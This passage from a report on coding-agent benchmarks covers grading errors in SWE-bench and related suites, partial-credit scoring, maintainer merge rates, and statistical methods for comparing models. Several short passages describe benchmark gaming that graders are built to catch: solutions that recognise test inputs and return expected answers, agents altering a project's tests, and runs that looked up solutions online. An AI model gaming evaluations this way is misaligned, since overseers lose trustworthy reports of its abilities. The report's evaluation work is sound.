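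A correlation this high is also easier to get when agents differ widely in strength. Buchanan and colleagues found that changing the scaffold alone could lower an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. Among agents as closely matched as the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified, the same repairs could have changed the ranking much more.

Only some of the repairs to Terminal-Bench concerned the kind of defect that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. Besides the eight tasks with limits that were too tight, systems-analysis.ru's *Terminal Bench* counts nine that depended on outdated software, which leaves eleven whose instructions didn't match the tests. Outdated software probably hinders most agents alike, but a test that expects one developer's choices favours any model that knows those choices. Repairing SWE-bench might therefore change its ranking more than repairing Terminal-Bench did.

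### Why different audits find different errors

OpenAI's first audit mostly found tests that reject correct patches, partly because it examined tasks that a model kept failing. Tests that accept wrong patches are more likely to appear in tasks that models pass.

Zhang and colleagues looked for false acceptances directly, by damaging solutions known to be correct and checking whether the official tests rejected them. For 140 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they submitted the gold patch, an empty patch and, where possible, the gold patch with one of its added lines removed, and graded each three times. On 138 tasks, the tests accepted the gold patch and rejected the others every time. On the other two, both from SymPy, the verdicts changed between repeats.

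This result looks much better than OpenAI's, but the method can't detect narrow tests, because none of the three patches is a correct solution that differs from the gold patch. The tests for pylint-4551 would probably pass this check, since they accept the gold patch and reject an empty one.

Zhang and colleagues found DeepSWE's tests more lenient than Datacurve had. DeepSWE's developers wrote the tests by hand to accept any working implementation, and Datacurve's audit found a false rejection rate of 1.1% and a false acceptance rate of 0.3%. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference solutions, and on 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete solutions still got full marks. Both results can be right if models rarely leave out those blocks. A false acceptance rate therefore depends on which wrong solutions are tested, and it can change when a new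 model makes different mistakes.

### One author, exact matches and independent checks

Some benchmarks ask for an output instead of a patch, for example what a function returns or which files a bug affects. If one person writes the gold outputs and the grader looks for exact matches, the grader counts that person's mistakes as correct answers. With 200 tasks and 10 wrong gold outputs, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, while one that makes the same 10 mistakes and gets the rest right scores 100%.

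Exact matching also rejects correct answers written in a different form. A language model can judge answers more flexibly, but it also makes errors. MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark with 500 tasks, uses a language model to compare answers with a list of reference claims. When Zhang and colleagues submitted the same answer to this judge twice at temperature zero, the verdict changed on 72 tasks. The judge also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

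A second annotator can find many of the first annotator's mistakes by writing a new set of gold outputs without seeing the originals. If each person is wrong on 5% of the tasks, independently and never in the same way, they will disagree on about 10% of them (1 − 0.95²). In a set of 200 tasks, they can then find nearly every error by discussing only the 20 or so on which they disagree. A second person who only reads and approves the first set is likely to miss more errors. Comparing the two sets won't reveal a misunderstanding that both people share.

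Percentages of agreement need care when annotators only label tasks as sound or broken. If two reviewers each call 30% of the tasks broken, they would agree on 58% of them even if they chose at random (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 86% of the tasks, κ is (0.86 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

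Evaluators can avoid many false rejections by testing only what a program's users can observe. In *Multi-step SWE*, the tests reach a program only through its public interface, such as its commands or file formats, so its internal structure can't affect the grade. The developers also check that the instructions, or a source they refer to, specify everything the tests examine.

A more demanding check is to ask a second developer to solve the task from the description alone and then run the tests on that solution. Reviewers who have read the gold patch may find its choices obvious. A developer who hadn't seen the patch for pylint-4551 would probably have picked another name for `get_annotation`, and the import error would have exposed the defect before any model attempted the task.

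## Case: partial credit and maintainers' judgement in place of pass or fail

Even with fair tests and correct gold patches, pass/fail scoring loses information, because a change that passes 19 of 20 tests scores zero, the same as an empty change.

### How small differences compound

Suppose a task has ten independent requirements and a model meets each with probability p. It passes the task with probability p¹⁰:

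| Chance of meeting each requirement | Share of tasks passed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A model that meets 90% of the requirements passes 35% of the tasks, and one that meets 95% passes 60%, so a 5-point difference in skill looks like 25 points. Among weaker models, pass/fail scoring understates the difference instead. Going from 50% to 70% of the requirements is a much larger improvement, but it would add only about three solved tasks on a benchmark of 100 such tasks, and people would probably conclude that the model had hardly improved.

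Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about language models in general in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Researchers had reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, appeared suddenly once models reached a certain size. Many of those results came from metrics that required the whole answer to be right. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, scores improved gradually with model size.

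The table assumes that the requirements are independent, and real ones rarely are. If a model either understood a task and met all ten requirements or misunderstood it and met none, its pass rate would equal p. Measuring how strongly differences compound in practice requires a benchmark that records both kinds of score.

### How ExpertCrowd-SWE assigns credit

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is a benchmark of 100 tasks written by engineers from the freelance network Toptal for codebases they knew. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. The typical request is 148 words long, and the typical reference solution changes 471 lines. Seven models each attempted every task five times, and each attempt received a score between 0 and 1.

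The author of each task also wrote its grader, a list of typically ten criteria with weights that add up to 1. Most criteria automatically check the program's behaviour through its public interface, for example by storing a document and reading it back. Some criteria are blockers, which the change must meet to score above a cap, such as 0.60. There are also gates, which carry no weight but reduce the whole score to zero if the change fails them. A typical gate is that the agent must not alter the project's own tests.

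If cᵢ is the score on criterion i, wᵢ its weight and κ the task's cap, the score r of an attempt is:

- r = 0, if any gate fails
- r = min(Σ wᵢcᵢ, κ), if the gates pass but a blocker fails
- r = Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise

Suppose a task has a cap of 0.60 and a blocker with a weight of 0.10. A change that meets every criterion except the blocker has a weighted sum of 0.90, but the cap lowers its score to 0.60. A change that fails the blocker and meets only half of the criteria by weight scores 0.50, because its weighted sum is already below the cap. Either change would score zero if it also failed a gate.

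Before releasing a task, the developers ran its grader on the reference solution, on the untouched code and on a change that only added a comment. The reference solution had to meet every criterion and the other two had to fail every one, so that no solution could earn credit just for leaving existing features intact. SWE-bench's tests would need the same check if anyone used them for partial credit, because about 51 of the 52 tests in a typical task are regression tests, and an empty patch would score 98%.

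### Graded and strict rankings

The table compares each model's graded score with the share of its runs that earned full credit, which would be its score under an all-or-nothing rule. In this benchmark, a "run" is one attempt at one task, so most models have 500 runs.

| Model | Graded score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once in five | Tasks with full credit all five times |
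|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

The two rankings are almost the same. The first four models keep their places, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash moves from sixth to fifth under strict scoring. That change means little, because it depends on 15 full-credit runs against 5, and the graded scores of the bottom three don't differ significantly either. The leader changes, from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, only when models must succeed five times out of five.

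Counting only full-credit runs instead of using graded scores changes the size of the gaps between models much more than their order. Opus 5.5 has twice the graded score of Qwen 3.8 Max but 27 times as many full-credit runs. Full credit is still far more common than the independent calculation predicts. A model that met each of ten criteria independently with a probability of 0.673 would earn full credit in about 2% of its runs, but Opus 5.5 did so in 26.6%. Some tasks are easier than others, and a model that gets one part of a change right is more likely to get the rest right.

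Partial credit helps most with the weaker models. Vrdoljak and colleagues point out that strict scoring would squeeze the bottom four into a range of 1% to 4%, whereas their graded scores run from 32.2% to 40.0%. The graded scores also contain more evidence, which the wider range alone doesn't show, since multiplying every score by ten would widen it too. Gemini 3.8 Flash's graded lead over Qwen 3.8 Max is statistically significant and draws on all the tasks they share. Under strict scoring, the comparison would depend on 19 full-credit runs for Gemini and 5 for Qwen, on at most 14 tasks, with five of Gemini's 19 coming from a single task.

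Strict scoring also leaves out a lot of partial success. There are 699 model-task pairs rather than 700 because Gemini has no valid run on one task. In 564 of these pairs, the model never earned full credit, so strict scoring would record five failures. Under the graded rule, all five attempts scored zero in only 14 of those 564 pairs.

The developers selected these tasks because current models found them hard, which makes the advantage of partial credit look larger than on an easier benchmark. They also discarded and reran attempts that reached the limit on steps or output length, which affected 27 runs by Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have scored roughly 64%, about level with GPT-6 Astra. This is the worst case, since some of them might have earned partial credit, but a user would have had to deal with those attempts too.

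### What strict scoring has in its favour

Partly working code may be useless, so a database migration that moves nine tables correctly and corrupts the tenth shouldn't score 90%. Blockers and gates are meant for such cases, and they affected about one run in ten. Of the 3,495 runs, 274 had their scores lowered by a failed blocker and 80 had them reduced to zero by a failed gate. In one task about cancelling background jobs, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Without these rules, Opus 5.5's score would have been 3.7 points higher and GPT-6 Astra's 2.9 points higher, but the ranking would have stayed the same.

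A cap of 0.60 still gives a lot of credit to a change that lacks something essential, so the graded score isn't the share of work that a team could use. For a team that wants to merge changes without further work, Opus 5.5's 26.6% is closer to the relevant figure than its 67.3%. For a programmer who will finish the job by hand, a half-complete change might save hours or might take longer to understand than to rewrite. Nobody measured that time on these tasks.

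Another objection is that the weights are arbitrary. Counting tests is certainly arbitrary, because developers write many tests for some features and few for others, as the 98% for an empty SWE-bench patch shows. Weights chosen by an expert have a better basis but are still one person's opinion. A model that meets one criterion worth 0.4 beats a model that meets two worth 0.15 each, but it would lose if the expert had weighted all three equally.

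Luu replies that a strict cutoff is also an arbitrary formula, and usually a worse one, though its author doesn't have to write it down. In one Senior SWE-Bench task, a model passed with 121 lines where the reference had 61. One more line would have broken the benchmark's length rule and failed it. The results of ExpertCrowd-SWE suggest that the weights matter little for models whose scores are far apart, since even counting only perfect solutions did not change the order of the top four. The weights could easily decide the order of the bottom three.

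Models might also earn partial credit without solving the problem, so the developers tested the scoring with deliberately bad solutions. For 42 tasks they wrote a lazy change that had to score low. For 30 tasks they wrote a dishonest change that had to fail, such as one that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. For 35 tasks they checked that a different but valid solution passed. More than half of the tasks have none of these controls and rely on the checks with the untouched code and the added comment.

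The controls make cheating harder, but models can still earn points for honest partial work. Of Qwen 3.8 Max's 33.5 points, 32.5 came from changes that did not earn full credit. In principle, partial credit could rank the wrong model first. A model that completes half of every task would score 50%, ahead of a model that solves 40% of the tasks perfectly and earns nothing on the others. Under strict scoring, they would get 0% and 40%. ExpertCrowd-SWE shows no reversal this large, but readers can rule one out only because its developers published the share of full-credit runs alongside the graded scores.

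### Would maintainers merge the patches?

Partial credit raises the scores of unfinished work. Pass/fail tests can already overrate a finished patch, because the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, might reject a patch that passes every test.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems' abilities, hired four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests.

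The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would a real contribution, without knowing who or what had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a reason, and estimated how far it had got towards a version they would merge. METR asked them not to penalise missing tests, since the agents had not been told to write any. METR counted every patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one the maintainers would have rejected.

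Maintainers can disagree, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches to review, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68%. METR then divided every model's merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on roughly 58% of the tasks and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. Maintainers accepted about 40% of the model patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human-written patches.

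METR's error margins don't account for uncertainty in the 68% figure. With 47 patches, its standard error is 6.8 points, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The adjusted gap would then be between roughly 16 and 30 points, so it could be smaller than METR reports but would not disappear.

The gap also varied by project, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer and a project with high standards would look the same in these results.

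### What the maintainers objected to

Some rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of these faults differed between models. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of the tasks and GPT-5 on 61, so their benchmark scores were nearly equal, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge hardly rose. However, many attempts that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality, and a simple merge rate does not show this improvement either.

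METR repeated the analysis with a softer standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so the gap isn't only due to maintainers rejecting nearly finished patches over small details.

The main fault OpenAI's audits found was tests that reject correct code. Such tests would make the gap smaller, because some of the patches that METR counted as rejected would deserve a merge. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task (3.7%). With so few tasks, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR did not pick the patches at random.

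The study is weaker evidence of how useful the models are to a working programmer, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors normally receive comments and revise their patches. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the objections, and it does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a contribution, and they might have recognised some of the old human patches. The newest model in the study dates from 2025.

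The gap may also be growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference is not statistically significant. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

### FrontierCode

Paying maintainers to review every patch is too slow to repeat for every new model on a leaderboard. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October by Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, has maintainers write down their standards in advance. More than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning requests for their own projects into tasks with grading criteria.

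The grading method comes from the first version of the benchmark, which *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described in June. Like ExpertCrowd-SWE, it uses weighted criteria and blockers, but a failed blocker reduces the score to zero instead of only capping it. Blockers cover the requirements a maintainer would insist on, while the remaining criteria cover qualities such as readability, where a failure wouldn't necessarily stop a merge.

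An attempt in FrontierCode earns points only if it clears every blocker, and can earn at most 1, so the share of attempts that clear the blockers is at least as high as the score. Opus 5.5's 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore means that at least 45.5% of its attempts met the maintainers' minimum standard. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, the share of full-credit attempts can't be higher than the score and is usually much lower, so Opus 5.5's 67.3% is only an upper limit on the share of its attempts that earned full credit.

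Some of the checks go beyond ordinary tests:

- The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they must fail. If they pass, they can't detect the problem that the agent was supposed to fix.
- Limits on the number of lines or files, or on which files an agent may touch, catch unnecessary changes.
- A language model can adapt the tests to the names and wording that the agent chose, so that a different function name no longer fails a working solution.
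- Another language model reviews the code for qualities such as style and design.

One of the published tasks shows that merge-based grading can detect a fault that a test of the output would miss. The C++ project needs a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings to the error stream, and the agent has to use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line of a long warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was correct, so a test that compared outputs would pass. But if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its text, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this fault a blocker, and the solution scored zero.

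A critic could say that the grader enforces one developer's preference, the same fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench. The request doesn't explain how to print a multi-line warning, but Lu and colleagues want agents to infer such things from the surrounding code, as a good contributor would. So whether this zero is a grading error depends on whether the score is meant to measure working code or code that this project would accept.

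Version 2.0 has 43% more blocking criteria and gives more weight to thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and similar code nearby has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both. The developers also distrust the projects' own fixes, and in 80% of the tasks the reference solution differs from the change the project merged.

The new version spreads the models out more:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
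|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models grew from 10.7 to 27.8 points. Compounding could have caused some of this, because every extra blocker is another chance to score zero. As a rough check, treating the scores as pass rates on independent blockers and raising them to the power 1.43 would lower Opus 5.5 to 42% and Kimi K3 to 31%. Opus 5.5 fell less than that and Kimi K3 much more, so the larger tasks or the new kinds of criteria must also have lowered the weaker models' scores.

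Cognition shows each model at whichever level of reasoning effort gave the best result, which favours models that offer more levels. Its evidence for better grading is also hard to interpret, because the June announcement describes the same 81% improvement over SWE-bench Pro as a lower rate of false acceptances in one place and as fewer grading errors of all kinds in another. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page that tracks the results, reports that version 1.1 gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online.

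### Noise from human and model graders

People and language models often give different verdicts when they judge the same patch twice, whereas a test suite usually gives the same one. METR's reviewers rejected 32% of merged human patches, which suggests the size of the problem, though changed standards may explain some of the rejections. If reviewers reject good patches at that rate, whichever model wrote them, and never accept bad ones, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 6.8 and takes about twice as many tasks to detect. Dividing the measured lead by 0.68 corrects its size but increases its standard error by the same factor, so the comparison becomes no more certain.

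Luu measured the noise of a model grader separately from that of the models under test. He had the grader of Senior SWE-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the existing solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ten more times. The verdict on whether a solution was "tasteful" differed from the official one 23% of the time. The noise came mostly from the judgement of relative taste, which changed in 32% of cases. Verdicts on more specific criteria were much steadier, changing in 5% of cases for whether a solution followed the project's practices and in 3% for a rubric written for the task.

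Averaging ten gradings would remove most of this noise, but not a grader's bias. A grader that rates the style of its own company's models more highly would favour them in every run. When Luu replaced Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader, the number of solutions counted as tasteful fell by more than half for both models, and the data don't show which grader was right.

ExpertCrowd-SWE limits the problem by using model graders for criteria in only 10 of the 100 tasks, and those criteria carry 0.85% of the benchmark's total weight. Unless one of them is also a blocker, a grader that got every verdict wrong could change a model's score by at most 0.85 points. The drawback is that the benchmark barely assesses readability and style, which were among the reasons METR's maintainers gave for rejecting patches that worked.

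## Case: reporting a gain of 35 tasks out of 731

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on 1,700 expert-written tasks from the data company Surge AI. They then compared the original and trained models on six benchmarks. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, with one run each, the original solved 439 and the trained model solved 474.

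The abstract reports the 35-task gain as a rise from 60.1% to 64.8%. An appendix gives a 95% confidence interval for the gain, from −0.2 to 9.7 percentage points, and a p-value of 0.059.

### Rebuilding the interval by hand

The gain is 35/731, or 4.8 points. Treating the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.6005 × 0.3995/731 + 0.6484 × 0.3516/731) = 2.53 points

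Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives 4.96 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 9.7. Mehta and colleagues used a method designed to work on small benchmarks too, but with 731 tasks the two methods give similar results. The gain is 1.89 standard errors. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

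If the trained model had solved two more tasks, p would have been below 0.05, but the evidence would have been almost the same. The confidence interval is therefore a better guide than whether p crosses that threshold. The interval includes both no gain and a gain of nearly 10 points, so it would be equally wrong to write that the training "had no effect on SWE-bench Pro" or that it certainly helped.

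### What pairing could change

The calculation does not account for both models having attempted the same tasks. Mehta and colleagues point out that this makes it conservative if the two models' results are positively correlated. They ran both models on this benchmark themselves, so they could have made a paired comparison, but their table lists only the totals.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the verdicts differed on 155 tasks. The trained model must then have won 95 of these and the original 60. McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.006, and its mid-p version 0.005. The standard error of the difference falls to:

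√(155 − 35²/731) / 731 = 1.69 points

The interval becomes 1.5 to 8.1 points, although the gain is still 35 tasks. If the two models' successes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 344 tasks, and the paired standard error would again be 2.53 points. With fewer than about 300 disagreements, p would be below 0.05. The published totals don't show how many disagreements there were.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
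|---|---|
| Totals only: −0.2 to 9.7 points, p = 0.059 | In one run each, the trained model solved 35 more tasks. The true gain could be anything from zero to almost 10 points. |
| Hypothetical paired result: 1.5 to 8.1 points, p = 0.006 | In this scaffold, the trained model solves more tasks of this kind than the original, probably by 1.5 to 8.1 points. |
| Five benchmarks combined: 3.0 to 11.0 points, p < 0.001 | Across these benchmarks taken together, the trained model does better. |

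The last row is the paper's strongest evidence. It comes from a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares the models within each benchmark and then combines the results. With the public DeepSWE score as the baseline, the five separate p-values range from 0.028 to 0.089, and none would be significant after Holm's correction for five comparisons. The combined test is therefore good evidence that the trained model is better overall, but it doesn't establish a gain on SWE-bench Pro in particular.

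There was only one training run, and another with different random choices might have produced a better or worse model. None of these results therefore shows how well the training method would work a second time.

### A reporting procedure

1. Name the quantity to estimate.
2. Fix the comparison and the number of runs before seeing any results.
3. Average each task over its runs.
4. Resample whole tasks to get an interval for the difference.
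5. Report the difference with that interval, not two scores with separate error bars.
6. List exclusions and failed runs, and recalculate with them counted as failures.
7. Disclose what is known about the grader's errors.

For this comparison, the quantity in step 1 could be the gain on these 731 tasks, the gain on similar tasks, or the training method's average gain. Estimating the first requires repeated runs, the second also requires many tasks, and the third requires repeated training.

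Step 2 matters because researchers who see the results first can choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that looks best. Mehta and colleagues decided in advance to test the final version of the model, and they tuned nothing on the benchmarks. One result still depended on the choice of baseline. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks, the trained model solved 49. The original model solved 30 in the researchers' own run (p = 0.008), but its public leaderboard score corresponds to 35 (p = 0.055). They used the leaderboard score, the less favourable baseline, in the headline and reported both.

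The rules for combining data also need to be set in advance. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* ranks eight models using measurements from several rounds of testing. Switching between two equally defensible rules for combining the rounds changed the results of four models and moved the overall figure by 7 points.

Evaluators can use the formula from the ten-run study to calculate how many runs they need to detect the smallest gain of interest. The number also depends on whether the comparison is paired. If the true gain were 4.8 points, an unpaired comparison with a standard error of 2.53 points would detect it 47% of the time, while a paired comparison with the hypothetical standard error of 1.69 points would detect it 81% of the time. Evaluators should not keep adding runs until the difference becomes significant, because testing after each of five runs and stopping at the first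 significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

### Resampling whole tasks

Steps 3 and 4 use a paired bootstrap:

1. For each task, average each model's results over its runs, and subtract one average from the other.
2. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and allowing repeats. Each task brings both models' results with it.
3. Average the differences in this draw.
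4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages. The 250th and the 9,750th are the ends of the 95% interval.

In the hypothetical example, the differences would be +1 for 95 tasks, −1 for 60 and 0 for 576, and the bootstrap would give an interval of about 1.5 to 8.1 percentage points. With three runs per model, each task's difference would be a multiple of one third. Also resampling the runs within each task would count part of the run noise twice, because the spread of the task averages already includes it.

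Resampling single verdicts instead of whole tasks would repeat the pooling mistake. Any group of related results should be resampled as a unit for the same reason. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests models on several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions, because the paraphrases are not independent. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

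Tasks can be related to each other as well. The 731 tasks come from only 11 projects, and training might help more on some projects than on others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such cases. Applied to the paired differences d, with average d̄, the formula is:

clustered SE = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄))

The sum covers every ordered pair of different tasks from the same project. If the same model tends to do better across a project's tasks, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows.

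Even a weak correlation within projects can widen the interval substantially when each project has many tasks. With about 66 tasks per project, a correlation of 0.01 between the differences multiplies the variance by 1.65, and the hypothetical interval becomes 0.5 to 9.1 points. With a correlation of 0.03, it becomes −0.9 to 10.5 points, and the gain is no longer significant. A bootstrap can account for the correlation by drawing whole projects instead of tasks, though 11 projects are too few for either method to be reliable. Evaluators who only want to generalise to other tasks from the same 11 projects can draw tasks within each project.

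*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for this kind of analysis. The library takes a table of results per task instead of two totals, and all of its methods are decades old. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) presents a single regression model that includes Miller's paired and clustered calculations as special cases.

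### One difference instead of two error bars

For the Kimi comparison, separate 95% intervals would run from 56.5% to 63.5% for the original model and from 61.3% to 68.2% for the trained model. These intervals overlap, but they would overlap by the same amount even if the paired test gave p = 0.006, because they don't reflect how often the models disagree.

Vrdoljak and colleagues give good examples of how to report uncertainty in their results for ExpertCrowd-SWE, the benchmark with partial credit. Each score has one interval for task-sampling noise and a run-to-run interval for noise between runs. The difference between two models has a paired interval, from a bootstrap with 2,000 draws.

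Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5% ± 3.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 40.0% ± 4.3, where the margins include task-sampling noise. The difference is significant because its paired interval, 1.6 to 10.5 points, excludes zero, even though the two models' separate intervals overlap.

Run-to-run intervals can mislead in the other direction. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% ± 1.9 and GPT-6 Astra 63.7% ± 1.5, so their run-to-run intervals don't overlap. But the paired interval over tasks runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points, which includes zero. Opus 5.5 probably does better on these 100 tasks, but the benchmark doesn't establish that it would do better on others.

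The run-to-run intervals are also somewhat too narrow. Vrdoljak and colleagues multiply the standard error by 1.96, but the multiplier should be 2.78 because the spread is estimated from only five runs. This correction widens ± 1.9 to ± 2.7.

A sign-flip permutation test compares each of the other models with the top model. If two models are equally good, each task's difference could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test flips the signs at random 20,000 times and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the observed one. For Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, this gives p = 0.20 after Holm's correction.

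In *MINDFORGE*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) chose statistical tests to suit the type of data. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B with a version they had trained on records of a stronger model building whole programs. They used McNemar's exact test for pass/fail results from one run, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with one value per task, for fractional scores and averages over three runs. They computed confidence intervals with a paired bootstrap and applied Holm's correction to all nine comparisons.

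One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Pro, which they ran three times per model on the same 731 tasks. The gain was 5.9 points, with an interval from 4.0 to 7.9. Treating one run of each model as an independent sample would have given an interval from roughly 0.8 to 11.0. The gain is only about a point larger than Kimi's, but comparing the models task by task and repeating the runs make the evidence for it far stronger.

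Pairing doesn't always help. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.6-27B solved only two tasks, and the trained version solved 18 others but neither of those two. Because the two models had no solved tasks in common, the paired test was about as sensitive as an unpaired one.

### Missing runs and grading errors

On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained Kimi model's 74 runs failed because of the scaffold, and Mehta and colleagues left them out. The model passed 8 of the remaining 66, or 12.1%. Counting the eight failed runs as unsolved lowers the score to 10.8% and raises p from 0.010 to 0.016. The paper reports both results, so readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exclusion.

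On SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of 20 very long tasks, one task needed a type of GPU that the researchers did not have. They scored it as failed for both models. This treats the models equally, but only the other 19 tasks actually compare them.

For step 7, an evaluator using SWE-bench Pro should cite OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. If Datacurve's error rates were the same for both models and the measured gap were 0.675 times the true one, the true gain would be about 7.1 points. Its interval, from −0.3 to 14.4, would still include zero.

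The error rates may differ between the models. Kimi was trained on tasks that specified exact interfaces and was rewarded for matching them, which might also help it pass overly strict tests. To find out, evaluators could have programmers review a random sample of the tasks on which the verdicts differ, without knowing which model wrote which patch. This would show how many of the trained model's wins came from grading errors, although it would miss tasks where the tests wrongly failed both models.

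### Why ordinary intervals fail on small benchmarks

The trained Kimi model's largest gain was on SWE-Marathon, where it solved 5 of the 20 tasks and the original solved 1. This gain of 20 percentage points is also the least certain result in the paper.

The ordinary interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. With few results, the approximation is poor. For 1 success in 20, the ordinary interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a success rate can't be negative. On Terminal-Bench 4, the original model solved none of 66 tasks. Its ordinary interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that it would certainly fail every similar task. A bootstrap gives the same interval, because every sample drawn from 66 failures contains only failures.

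Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem on 80,000 simulated benchmarks with between 3 and 100 tasks. At 100 tasks, ordinary intervals with a nominal level of 95% contained the true success rate 92.5% of the time. At smaller sizes they did worse, and so did the bootstrap. For a single score, the researchers recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a score p on n tasks is:

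(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson score interval is 0.9% to 23.6% for 1 of 20, 11.2% to 46.9% for 5 of 20, and 0% to 5.5% for 0 of 66.

The interval that Mehta and colleagues report for the difference, Newcombe's hybrid score interval, combines two Wilson intervals. Its lower end uses the distance from the trained model's score down to its lower limit and from the original's score up to its upper limit. The upper end uses the other two distances:

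- lower end = 0.20 − √((0.250 − 0.112)² + (0.236 − 0.050)²) = −0.032
- upper end = 0.20 + √((0.469 − 0.250)² + (0.050 − 0.009)²) = 0.423

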